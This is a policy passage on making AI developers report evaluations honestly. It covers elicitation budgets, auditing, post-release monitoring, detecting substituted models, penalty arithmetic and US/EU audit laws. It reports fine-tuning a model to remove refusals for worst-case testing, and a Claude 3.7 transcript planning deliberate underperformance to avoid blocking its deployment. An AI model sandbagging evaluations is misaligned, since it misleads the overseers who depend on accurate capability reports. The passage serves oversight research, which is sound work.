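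The FrontierMath result is rough, because it comes from only 12 problems and the gains varied widely. The scores also count a task as solved if any of a model's answers was right. That is reasonable for finding out what a model can do, but it overstates how well the model would serve an ordinary user. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when models were told whether their answers were right and 8.3 when they weren't. Hackers often get such feedback, since they can see whether an attack worked.

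AISI's results on hacking puzzles are more worrying for a regulator. All ten models AISI tested were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt, so even that budget didn't show the most they could do. Newer models also generally achieved more with large budgets, so a test with a fixed budget may understate capability more with each new generation of models.

Even a small computing budget can raise a model's measured capability. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used eight hours on one advanced AI chip, with no outside help, to raise an open model's success rate on hacking puzzles from a high-school competition by more than 40% relative to the baseline. They tried repeated attempts, longer attempts, rewritten prompts, a redesigned workflow, and training the model on its own successful solutions. The test set had only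 36 puzzles, and the model was much weaker than today's best.

Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a model's safety training conceals. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They imagined an attacker with skilled staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing. They first trained the model to stop refusing, then to answer biology questions with the help of a web browser. On one test of dangerous biological knowledge, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version did better than human experts. An audit of only the released model would have seemed to confirm that it lacked this knowledge.

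Even the fine-tuned version was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, and it scored below OpenAI's o3 on most of the biology tests.

A larger budget doesn't always improve a model's score. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that a much larger token budget made a negligible difference for one model on the Cybench hacking puzzles. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench rose with budget, though unevenly, but that a larger budget brought no meaningful improvement on a test of defending against attacks. The two studies tested different models, which may explain why they disagree about Cybench.

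An auditor should keep increasing the budget and record how the score changes. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the auditor hasn't found the model's limit. If it has levelled off, a larger budget probably won't help, but a different method might. Wallace and colleagues had substantially raised many of their model's biology scores by fine-tuning it, but having it answer repeatedly and taking the most common answer didn't improve its scores on two of their biology tests.

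### Deliberate understatement and cheap testing

Suppose safety duties begin at a score of 50%. A developer tests its model with the usual budget and reports 42%, and an auditor with ten times the budget gets 54%. The duties should apply to the model, but the developer's report may have been accurate. The developer may have hidden a higher score, stopped testing because 42% suited it, or tested in good faith but with less skill than the auditor.

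A fine for hiding a known result wouldn't deter a developer that stopped testing early. If an audit draws out the capability, the developer only has to accept the duties it would have had anyway, so its loss F is zero. To deter it, the regulator would have to audit every low report with perfect elicitation. A fine for every gap between the reported and audited results would bring the threshold back to 25%, but it would punish honest developers whenever an auditor knew a better method.

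A better approach is to require developers to put a minimum effort into testing and keep a record of it. For example, an auditor can use the logs to verify that a developer removed the model's refusals, fine-tuned it for the task, allowed ten million tokens per attempt and got a success rate of 12%, whereas nobody can verify the claim that "this model can't write working exploits". The regulator could then fine a developer for skipping the work or misdescribing it, without having to prove what the developer suspected about its model. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators specify how they ran a test and report scores over a range of computing budgets. Those scores would also show whether a developer stopped while the score was still rising.

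Developers have done some of this voluntarily. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the dangerous fine-tuned versions and says that an internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the larger model had not reached the company's "High" threshold for biological and chemical or cyber risk. Wallace and colleagues published only the outline of their training method, so outsiders can't repeat the work exactly, but they can see that it went far beyond a few prompts. The evaluations in the system cards for OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet involved less effort. They used only repeated attempts, one of the five ways to strengthen a hacking agent that Wei and colleagues studied.

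These records can also help show whether a developer understated a capability on purpose. If it allowed ten million tokens per problem for the scores in its launch post but only 100,000 for its safety filing, it knew how to test more thoroughly. The auditor should ask for the records of both evaluations.

Documentation can't show that the effort was competent, since a developer can waste ten million tokens on a bad prompt. The required minimum also has to rise as models get better at using larger budgets. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that evaluators assessing the risk of misuse must be better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. A regulator could therefore base the minimum on the resources of likely attackers, as Wallace and colleagues did, although it may not know what a hostile government could achieve.

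This benchmark doesn't work if the danger comes from the AI system acting on its own, because the system may be able to use abilities that no human has elicited. It may also underperform deliberately. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 in a test whose instructions said that a high biology score would prevent its deployment. The model planned to give enough wrong answers to stay below 50%, then reconsidered and submitted the correct ones. If a model carried out such a plan, even an honest developer with complete records could report a score that was far too low.

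## What does monitoring after release add?

Once a developer releases a model, people use it for months on tasks of their own choosing, and they may find things that every auditor missed. Monitoring gives an evaluator a second chance to expose a false report, but by then the developer has had time to profit from the lie. In the running example, suppose that audits expose 10% of false reports. Monitoring must expose about 22% of the remaining false reports to deter lying if the developer keeps what it earned in the meantime, or about 17% if it has to pay that back.

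### Volkswagen's diesel cars

From the 2009 model year onwards, Volkswagen's diesel cars passed US laboratory emissions tests using software that detected the test and cut pollution while it lasted. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements from three diesel cars driven on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. The two Volkswagens emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, although both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road too.

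The road measurements alone didn't prove that Volkswagen had cheated. Hills and hard acceleration raise a car's emissions, and the company blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. This explanation was less convincing because the BMW's emissions had stayed low in similar driving. Volkswagen recalled some cars for a software update, but regulators tested them again and still found high emissions. After regulators refused to approve its next diesel models without an explanation, the company admitted in September 2015 that it had installed cheating software.

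An AI evaluator can make the same kind of comparison. If a model does much worse on customers' tasks than its developer's report suggests, and other developers' models don't, the evaluator has good reason to demand that developer's records. Volkswagen had to answer to regulators because they controlled its permission to sell cars, but a benchmark owner can do little more than remove a score from its list.

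### Evidence from testers, users and insiders

Public re-testing is the easiest kind of monitoring to arrange. Anyone with a customer account can run a public benchmark on the released model, as Epoch AI did with o3, and may be unable to reproduce the published score. Customers can't check scores from internal tests this way.

Repeated tests can show that an old report no longer applies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a name that OpenAI can reassign to updated versions. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A safety report from the time of the first test could have been accurate when written but misleading two months later.

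Records of how people use a model are stronger evidence that its developer understated a capability than that it overstated one. If a developer reported that its model couldn't find serious software flaws and customers then use it to find several, the report was wrong. The developer may still have been honest, since the customers may have had better tools. If customers instead complain that a model with a high programming score fails at their work, their work may differ from the benchmark. Complaints also can't establish a failure rate, because nobody counts the successful attempts.

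An incident can also reveal that the system in use isn't the one the developer evaluated. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three cases in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of xAI's Grok with altered standing instructions. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

Whistleblowers can contradict claims that outside tests can't check, such as how many times a company ran a test before choosing which result to publish. LeCun's remark about Meta's Llama 4 results is evidence of this kind, but it was too vague for anyone to verify. An employee is more useful to an evaluator if they say which logs to request.

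Rivals have the skill and the motive to test one another's claims. Employees of Cohere helped uncover Meta's private model versions on Chatbot Arena. Yet *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that Cohere's own terms forbid benchmarking of its service. It also finds that six of nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking or contain wording about competing products that could plausibly cover it. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under a clause about competing products, and according to press reports, Anthropic's concerns included benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith benchmarking in the public interest. A rival chooses which results to publicise, so an evaluator should repeat the rival's test before acting on the result.

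### Is the developer still serving the model it tested?

A developer can report a score honestly and later serve customers a different model. The name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases over 19 months. Abraham and Bucknall looked for a way to link the model behind a customer's account to the one in the developer's safety report. Seven of the nine developers they studied published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that link. Anthropic came closest by naming the exact version it had tested, but some of its dangerous-capability scores were the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. One person did the study's scoring, and a co-author checked the evidence.

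Outsiders can check whether a provider has substituted a different model by comparing the served model's answers with those of a reference copy. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested several ways of doing this against a provider that wants to save money. Software trained to tell models apart by their writing was right only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, at distinguishing a compressed copy from the original. A statistical test that compared the two sets of answers worked in some cases, but it also did no better than chance when only 20% of the answers came from the substitute.

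Benchmarks weren't much help in detecting substituted models either. A compressed version of Meta's Llama 3 70B scored 33.2% on GPQA Diamond, higher than the original's 29.6%. A provider can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model, much as Volkswagen's software recognised emissions tests. If a substitute performs as well as the original, customers lose little capability, but Cai and colleagues warn that small changes may affect a model's safety.

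A newer method does better with text alone. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. An honest provider may use unusual settings that affect the whole batch of answers, so the method first adjusts for any shift the answers share. It then counts the answers that remain very surprising and compares the count with a limit based on many legitimate settings. In 13 of 16 test conditions, it detected a provider that substituted 10% of answers in at least 69% of trials, using 200 requests that cost less than 16 cents in total.

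The weak results came from an earlier release of the same model. In one condition, the method never detected this older model when it supplied 10% of the answers, and detected it only 7% of the time when it supplied 25%. False alarms occurred in at most 6.9% of checks on any of 26 ordinary, honest services. That rate is reasonable for a single check, but an honest service checked weekly would fail three or four times a year at that rate. An alarm should therefore lead to an investigation before any penalty.

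Continuous monitoring is much cheaper when a provider reveals log probabilities, which measure how likely the model is to produce each possible next word fragment. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly send the single letter "x", ask for one fragment in reply, and average each candidate fragment's log probability across the requests. They compare two periods by measuring the gap between their averages, then shuffle the results between the periods many times to see how often chance would produce a gap as large. In laboratory tests, the method detected changes as small as one step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 or more for two earlier methods.

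Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services from ten providers for over four months and found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, with none at OpenAI. No provider confirmed what had happened. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, although one of those said that it made changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and only 23% of the services the team could reach through a large marketplace returned log probabilities, which the method needs.

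Reference copies are harder to get for the most capable models. *API-TAIL* needs the advertised model's weights, which developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret for their leading models. Chauvin and colleagues' method doesn't need the weights, but it can only show that a model has changed since monitoring began. By then, the developer may already have replaced the version it tested. An auditor with access before release could avoid this problem by recording the model's answers and log probabilities for a set of secret prompts, then repeating the prompts through ordinary customer accounts after release.

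Trusted hardware would give firmer proof of which model is running. Cai and colleagues ran a small model on a secure graphics chip, and it lost less than 3% of its output speed under heavy use. That overhead is far smaller than in the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, but the provider has to install the system and let outsiders check it.

### Making the developer pay for a mismatch

A contract can attach a penalty to a mismatch between the declared and the observed model. Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, imagines a company that insures an AI agent and declares which model operates it. The insurer expects a certain rate of invalid commands and attempted destructive actions from that model, and it charges a penalty if the observed rates don't fit. Chen proves that the smallest penalty that deters a false declaration is

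gain from the false declaration / chance of detection.

With a gain of 1 and a 25% chance of detection, the penalty has to be 4, as in the running example, where an exposed liar gives up its gain of 1 and loses another 3. If the insurer has no chance of detecting a profitable false declaration, no finite penalty can deter it.

Some substitutions would be easy to detect. In Chen's data, one model produced invalid commands 36% of the time and three others produced none. If an operator declared one of those three but used the unreliable model, ten commands would include at least one invalid command about 99% of the time, assuming failures are independent. An older release of the declared model might be nearly impossible to detect, as it was in *API-TAIL*.

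Paying for results can give an AI provider a reason to use a weaker model if customers are free to leave. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) analyses data in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded at 61% of tasks and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 50%, but Opus cost 3.4 times as much to run. Suppose a customer pays for each success and leaves after the first. The provider receives the same single payment with either model but spends 2.75 times as much on average to earn it with Opus, so it does better with the weaker model. The proposed remedy is to tie payment to a statistical test, updated as results come in, of which model the customer is getting. The customer has to offer more money when the models are harder to tell apart.

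### How much monitoring deters a false report?

Take the running example's gain of 1 and loss of 3, and let the overall chance that an audit exposes the lie be 10%, for instance because the evaluator audits 20% of high claims and each audit catches half of the lies. If the audit stage fails, monitoring exposes the lie with probability m. Suppose the developer then loses 3 but keeps the 1 it has already earned. Its average profit from lying is

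0.1 × (−3) + 0.9 × [m × (1 − 3) + (1 − m) × 1] = 0.6 − 2.7m.

This reaches zero when m is 0.6/2.7, or about 22%. If the developer also has to repay the early gain, its result after late exposure is −3 instead of −2. The average profit becomes

0.1 × (−3) + 0.9 × [m × (−3) + (1 − m) × 1] = 0.6 − 3.6m,

which reaches zero when m is 0.6/3.6, or about 17%.

Whistleblowers alone could make m this large. If ten employees know a report is false and each has a 2% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is 18%. This assumes that they decide independently, but they may not if they all fear the same manager. Also, m covers only lies that audits have missed, which may be unusually hard to detect. For example, a developer that fools an auditor by recognising test questions will fool a public re-test in the same way.

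Requiring a developer to repay its early gain from lying matters most when the penalty for exposure is small. If the penalty is only 0.5, apart from any gain the developer loses, a developer that keeps its early gain benefits from lying even if monitoring always exposes the lie. If it must repay that gain, monitoring deters lying once m, the chance that monitoring exposes the lie, reaches 63%.

Delay weakens the threat because people care less about distant losses. If a developer values a dollar one year from now at 80 cents, a loss of 3 in two years matters as much as a loss of 1.92 today. Some developers may also be unable to pay by the time monitoring exposes them. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies accidents caused by people and firms with too little money to pay for the harm. The table shows how high m must be in each case.

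| When monitoring exposes the lie | If the developer keeps its early gain | If it must repay the gain |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 22% | 17% |
| After two years | 35% | 26% |
| After two years, with a 50% chance that it can pay nothing | 69% | 52% |
| After six years | 85% | 64% |
| After six years, with a 50% chance that it can pay nothing | Impossible | Impossible |

Volkswagen confessed more than six years after the first cars with its cheating software went on the road. An AI start-up that expects to sell itself or fail within two years may reasonably ignore a penalty that could take that long to arrive.

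Charging interest on penalties helps offset the effect of delay. If the developer had to repay its early gain with 25% annual interest, which offsets its impatience, the requirement after two years would fall from 26% to 23%. A deposit helps when a developer might be unable to pay, because the evaluator already holds the money, but it can be expensive for honest developers. Locking up $40 million for two years without interest would cost a developer this impatient $14.4 million in today's terms, more than the $10 million that a high score earns in the example. A smaller deposit, or one that earns interest, would be more realistic.

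### When the evaluator can only take back the prize

Sometimes the evaluator can't fine a liar and can only withdraw what is left of the liar's reward. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) studies a competition for one prize in which the organiser learns the winner's true quality only after the award. If the prize goes to the highest claim, everyone makes the highest possible claim, and the organiser does no better than choosing at random. A weak competitor has almost no chance of winning if it tells the truth, so it would rather lie and keep the prize until the organiser finds out.

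Suppose 100 developers compete for a five-year government contract, and half of their models meet the agency's standard. The agency discovers the winner's true quality after one year and can then cancel the contract. It can remove the incentive to lie by shortlisting all 50 developers that claim to meet the standard and a random 20% of those that admit they don't, then drawing the winner at random from the shortlist. A weak developer that lies is certain to be shortlisted but, if it wins, would keep the contract for only one year. If it is honest, it has a 20% chance of being shortlisted but would keep the contract for all five years. The two options are equally attractive. When every developer is honest, the shortlist contains 50 that meet the standard and 10 that don't, so the winner meets it 83% of the time.

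If a lie takes four years to discover, the liar keeps most of the contract, so the agency has to shortlist 80% of the weak developers. The winner then meets the standard only 56% of the time, barely better than a lottery among all 100 developers. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk find that a similar shortlist is best when there are many competitors. When there are only a few, the organiser should give the prize to the competitor with the highest claim, but set a minimum and a maximum for claims to limit how much exaggerating can improve anyone's chances.

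The agency could check the leading claim before the award, as in the favoured-agent rule of Ben-Porath and colleagues, so that a weak developer that lies gets nothing. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk point out that a later check would work equally well if the organiser were certain to recover the whole prize. An agency that expects to discover the truth late should therefore spread its payments over the life of the contract.

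### Harms for which late detection is too late

Repayment can compensate a customer who bought a weaker model than the developer advertised, but it can't undo every harm. Volkswagen agreed in 2016 to a US settlement worth up to $14.7 billion, much of it for buying back and repairing cars, but the pollution had already occurred. If a developer understates a model's ability to help build a biological weapon, an attack might be the first clear evidence that the report was wrong. If the developer has published the model's weights, it also can't recall the copies.

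*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares making people pay for the harm they cause with regulating them beforehand. The choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether those responsible could pay for the harm, how likely they are to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Developers usually know their models better than regulators do, which favours liability. But a cyberattack may be hard to trace to a particular model, and the damage from a disaster could exceed everything the developer owns. Both problems favour regulation. Shavell concludes that activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment generally need direct restrictions.

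A companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), argues that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack information and liability is a weak threat to those who may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. For AI reports, this suggests that evaluators should audit reassuring safety reports before release and rely more on monitoring for advertised scores, where a refund can repair most of the damage from a false score. Monitoring can't replace audits of models that a company uses only internally.

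### Using monitoring to choose the next audits

Abraham and Bucknall propose rules for changes to deployed systems. A large shift in measured capability would require a full re-evaluation, and a shift in general behaviour would require new documentation. A developer would also have to disclose changes to components such as safety filters or standing instructions, even if the model stayed the same. The numerical limits are still undecided. A developer could also keep the model's answers to the monitoring questions stable while its behaviour changed elsewhere, so evaluators would need to replace some of the questions regularly and keep others secret.

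Monitoring is especially valuable to an evaluator that has no binding audit rule. In the earlier example of such an evaluator, an audit costs 1 and exposing a false claim is worth 10, so the evaluator audits only if at least 10% of the claims are false. If 5% of high claims are false, and monitoring flags 60% of false claims and 10% of true ones, then 24% of the flagged claims are false. Flagged claims are then well worth auditing, even though a high claim chosen at random is not.

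Developers would respond by lying less, and lying would settle at the level where 10% of flagged claims and 1.8% of all high claims are false. Among the same 100 developers, that is about one false claim instead of five or six. If exposed developers repay their gains immediately, the evaluator needs only two or three audits per round instead of 14. These figures assume that auditing a flagged claim always reveals the truth, and that exposing a lie after release is as valuable as exposing it before.

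Developers will also learn which signals attract an audit and try to avoid them, so the evaluator should keep some audits for unflagged reports.

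## Who audits AI developers today, and what do they risk by misreporting?

As of late 2026, no American state requires an outside audit of an AI developer's reports. Illinois will require the largest developers to undergo one every year from 2028, but each developer will choose and pay its own auditor. California and New York prohibit false statements about catastrophic risks but don't require anyone to check those statements. The European Commission can test models and impose much larger fines, but it decides when to use these powers. The other arrangements depend on developers' promises.

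### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. Lawyers at the firm Skadden explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) that Illinois followed California and New York in imposing safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and went further by requiring independent audits.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers of these models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise the results of their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1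 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks unsupervised, or evading human control.

From January 2028, each of these developers must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year. In the theory's terms, the law fixes the chance of an audit at 100% in advance, so nobody can skip one because the reports look honest. The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read the materials on site without taking notes or making copies.

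The act doesn't make clear whether the auditor has to check any scores. It never mentions access to the model, and an auditor could interpret the task as confirming that the developer wrote a plan and followed it. If the plan calls for only light testing, a developer could pass that audit and still miss a dangerous capability. But the audit covers every duty in the same section of the act, including the duty not to make false statements about catastrophic risk. A conscientious auditor could therefore decide to re-run a safety test or inspect its logs.

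A yearly audit may also come too late. If a developer releases a model just after an audit, auditors may not examine the model's safety report for almost a year. If the report is false, the developer will by then have had most of the benefit.

The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report, and send the same version to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency, within 30 days of receiving the report. These officials may therefore find it hard to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

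### California and New York

Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A California Assembly analysis of what appears to be an earlier draft of SB 53, the state's main law on frontier AI, describes an audit requirement starting in 2030. Waiting until 2030 would have given the young auditing industry time to grow. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

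The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that California, New York and Illinois all require developers to send officials any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, usually every quarter. In California, these filings are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. A developer has good reason to understate a capability in such a filing, since customers won't see the low score. Illinois put this reporting duty in the section of its law that auditors must check. In California and New York, officials who doubt a filing have no regular audit to consult and may have to rely on an employee coming forward.

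California's SB 813 provides for independent verification organisations that can assess AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, says the framework is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January. CIO Dive reported that the companion bill, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

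Customers may suspect developers that avoid these audits, much as an evaluator would suspect a developer that withheld its signed test records. But an honest developer could plausibly decline an audit that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so customers can't infer much from a developer's decision not to have one.

### What a false statement costs

All three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it, and whether the developer follows its own safety plan. These prohibitions mainly cover understated capabilities. For example, a company breaks the law if it reports that its model can't carry out a devastating cyberattack on its own when the company's tests show that it can. An inflated mathematics score in a launch post is usually unrelated to catastrophic risk, so it falls under general rules on advertising and fraud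 instead.

The Illinois act exempts statements that were "made in good faith" and reasonable under the circumstances, as does California's. This protects developers who make honest errors. It may also protect a developer that tested its model with little effort and accurately reported the low score. The Attorney General would have to argue that relying on such a weak test was unreasonable, which is difficult when the law sets no minimum level of effort.

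The fines are small. Illinois and New York cap them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's limit is $1 million per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, and a California Assembly analysis shows that legislators had cut it from $10 million. In the running example, a developer gains $10 million from a false report. The table shows how likely exposure must be to deter the developer if, once exposed, it forfeits that gain and pays the maximum fine but loses nothing else.

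| Maximum fine | Chance of exposure needed to deter a false report |
|---|---|
| $1 million (first violation in all three states) | 91% |
| $3 million (later violations in Illinois and New York) | 77% |
| $10 million (California's limit before the cut) | 50% |
| $30 million (the loss in the running example) | 25% |

Even these figures may be too optimistic, because the Illinois act doesn't make a developer give up what it gained from the lie. A developer that keeps $10 million and pays a $1 million fine is still $9 million better off, even if it was certain to be caught. The Attorney General might be able to treat one lie as several violations, such as a false statement, a defective report and a breach of the developer's own safety plan. If the second and third counted as later violations, the fines would total at most $7 million, still less than the gain. State fines can therefore deter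 this lie only alongside other losses, such as cancelled contracts or a damaged reputation.

The Illinois act also has an unusual gap. It bans every developer of a frontier model from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but only those with revenue above $500 million face the fine.

In Illinois, only the Attorney General can sue, and the fines go into a fund connected to the Attorney General's office. If the office can spend that money on its own work, it has more reason to sue. In the model of an evaluator without a binding rule, that incentive would also reduce lying. The effect is probably small, since a complex lawsuit against a large AI company could cost more than a $1 million fine brings in.

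### Larger fines in Europe

The EU's AI Act allows much larger penalties. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models itself or through independent experts, and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. The offences include supplying incorrect or misleading information in response to its requests.

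For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million. If the developer gains $10 million by misreporting, the deterrence threshold falls to 10/610, or 1.6%. But a developer that large may also have more to gain. If a false safety report let it avoid a delay that would have cost $600 million, the threshold would be 50%.

The Commission doesn't have to audit any set share of reports. As in the tax models, the size of the fine may therefore matter less than how much the Commission values exposing a false report, compared with the staff time and legal risk of an investigation. It could value an early case against a prominent developer highly, because the case would show other companies that it is willing to act.

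Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that external evaluators often get limited model access, information and time, which can make their results less rigorous. They also point out that the EU's code of practice for these models calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

### Promises by the companies

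On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An external auditor could expose a false report, but the accord imposes no fine if a company limits what the auditor sees.

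Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed these embedded evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and committed Anthropic to them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

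By watching tests as they happen, an embedded evaluator could count unpublished runs and see whether the testers stopped early, which an annual auditor can't do. The arrangement is less valuable if the company can choose which teams the evaluator sees, stop it from publishing, or end its contract after a disagreement.

The next table compares these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who decides what to check | How likely a check is | Auditor's access | Largest fine for a false report |
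|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | The law sets the scope, and the developer picks the auditor | Certain, once a year from 2028 | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 53 | Attorney General | Discretionary | No regular audit | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Attorney General | Discretionary | No regular audit | $1 million, then $3 million |
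| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Developer and its chosen verifier | Voluntary | By agreement | SB 53's fine, if the statement concerns catastrophic risk |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Discretionary | Documents and the model | 3% of worldwide turnover |
| White House accord | Company and its auditor | Voluntary | By agreement | None |
| Embedded evaluators | Company and its evaluator | Continuous while the company keeps its promise | By agreement | None |

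No arrangement in the table uses random audits, even though they are the cheapest way to deter lying in most of the theory. Illinois requires an audit of every developer it covers, which makes sense for a handful of large companies. With eight developers, that takes only eight audits a year, and auditing a random sample would save money but could miss a serious false report.

### What an audit allows one to conclude

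An audit can range from a few weeks of access through a customer interface to permanent access to a company's computers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al.) defines four levels of assurance so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves. It describes its cost estimates as loose and very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss |
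|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Capabilities that take skilled elicitation; any intentional concealment |
| Moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Careless testing; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
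| High | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; material misrepresentations; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring equipment or involves several parties |
| Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

In a limited audit, the auditor gets access to several versions of the model and can switch off safety filters, but accepts most of what the company says about itself. The auditor might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues note that this wouldn't qualify as an audit under the standards of some other industries.

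A moderate audit is the lowest level that directly checks the developer's reports. The auditor reproduces a sample of the company's internal evaluations, reads some of the logs, removes the safeguards, and compares the model it tested with the one customers use. It can then say whether the company ran the sampled evaluations as described. Suppose the auditor reproduces three out of ten evaluations, chosen at random, and a re-run catches a false result 80% of the time. If the developer falsified one of the ten, the auditor has a 24% chance of catching it, just short of the 25% threshold in the running example. Reproducing a fourth evaluation raises the chance to 32%.

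At the high level, the auditor can examine any system or decision, inspect the internals of every model, and track how the company uses its computing power. Several auditors take part, and someone other than the company must pay them. The very high level is meant for situations such as a treaty between rival governments. It involves unannounced inspections, tamper-evident records, and bounties for whistleblowers who disclose hidden computing power.

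Limited audits are already feasible. Brundage and colleagues expected moderate audits to become feasible in early to mid-2026, given investment in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods. They thought audits at the high level might be ready in early 2027 and at the very high level in late 2027, but only if substantial investment began soon.

The Illinois act doesn't specify an audit level. Its auditors will see unredacted documents and assess the company's internal controls, as in a moderate audit, but the text doesn't explicitly require them to reproduce any evaluations. If a developer is willing to conceal evidence, a limited audit every year may deter it less than a moderate audit every other year.

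One weakness of the act is that a company with something to hide might willingly pay the fine to avoid an auditor. A developer that fails to arrange its audit faces a fine of at most $1 million the first time, roughly what a moderate audit would cost. Skipping later audits would save no money, because the fine could then reach $3 million.

### Who picks and pays the auditor

The Illinois act includes rules meant to keep auditors independent. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the results. The auditor must disclose any conflicts of interest. But the developer still chooses next year's auditor, so an auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient.

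The deterrence threshold applies to auditors too. Suppose an auditor has five clients, each worth $1 million in future profit, and one has filed a false report and will leave if the auditor exposes it. Letting the report pass keeps all five clients instead of four, but if someone checks the auditor's work and catches it, the auditor loses its licence and every client. Compared with exposing the report, letting it pass therefore gains the auditor $1 million if it isn't caught and costs it $4 million if it is, so a 20% chance of being caught is enough to deter it.

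An auditor with only one client is much harder to keep honest. It loses that client if it exposes a false report or if it is caught being lenient, so it has a reason to be lenient unless it is certain to be caught. This is a real danger in AI, where only a few companies are large enough to need such audits. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors at the moderate level and above to have more varied sources of income, and would require staff to wait before moving between an AI company and an auditor.

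There is good experimental evidence that these incentives matter. Industrial plants in Gujarat, a state in western India, had to choose and pay their own private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment that changed this system for a randomly chosen group of plants. Their auditors were assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and other technicians repeated some of the measurements to check the auditors' work. The remaining plants kept the old system.

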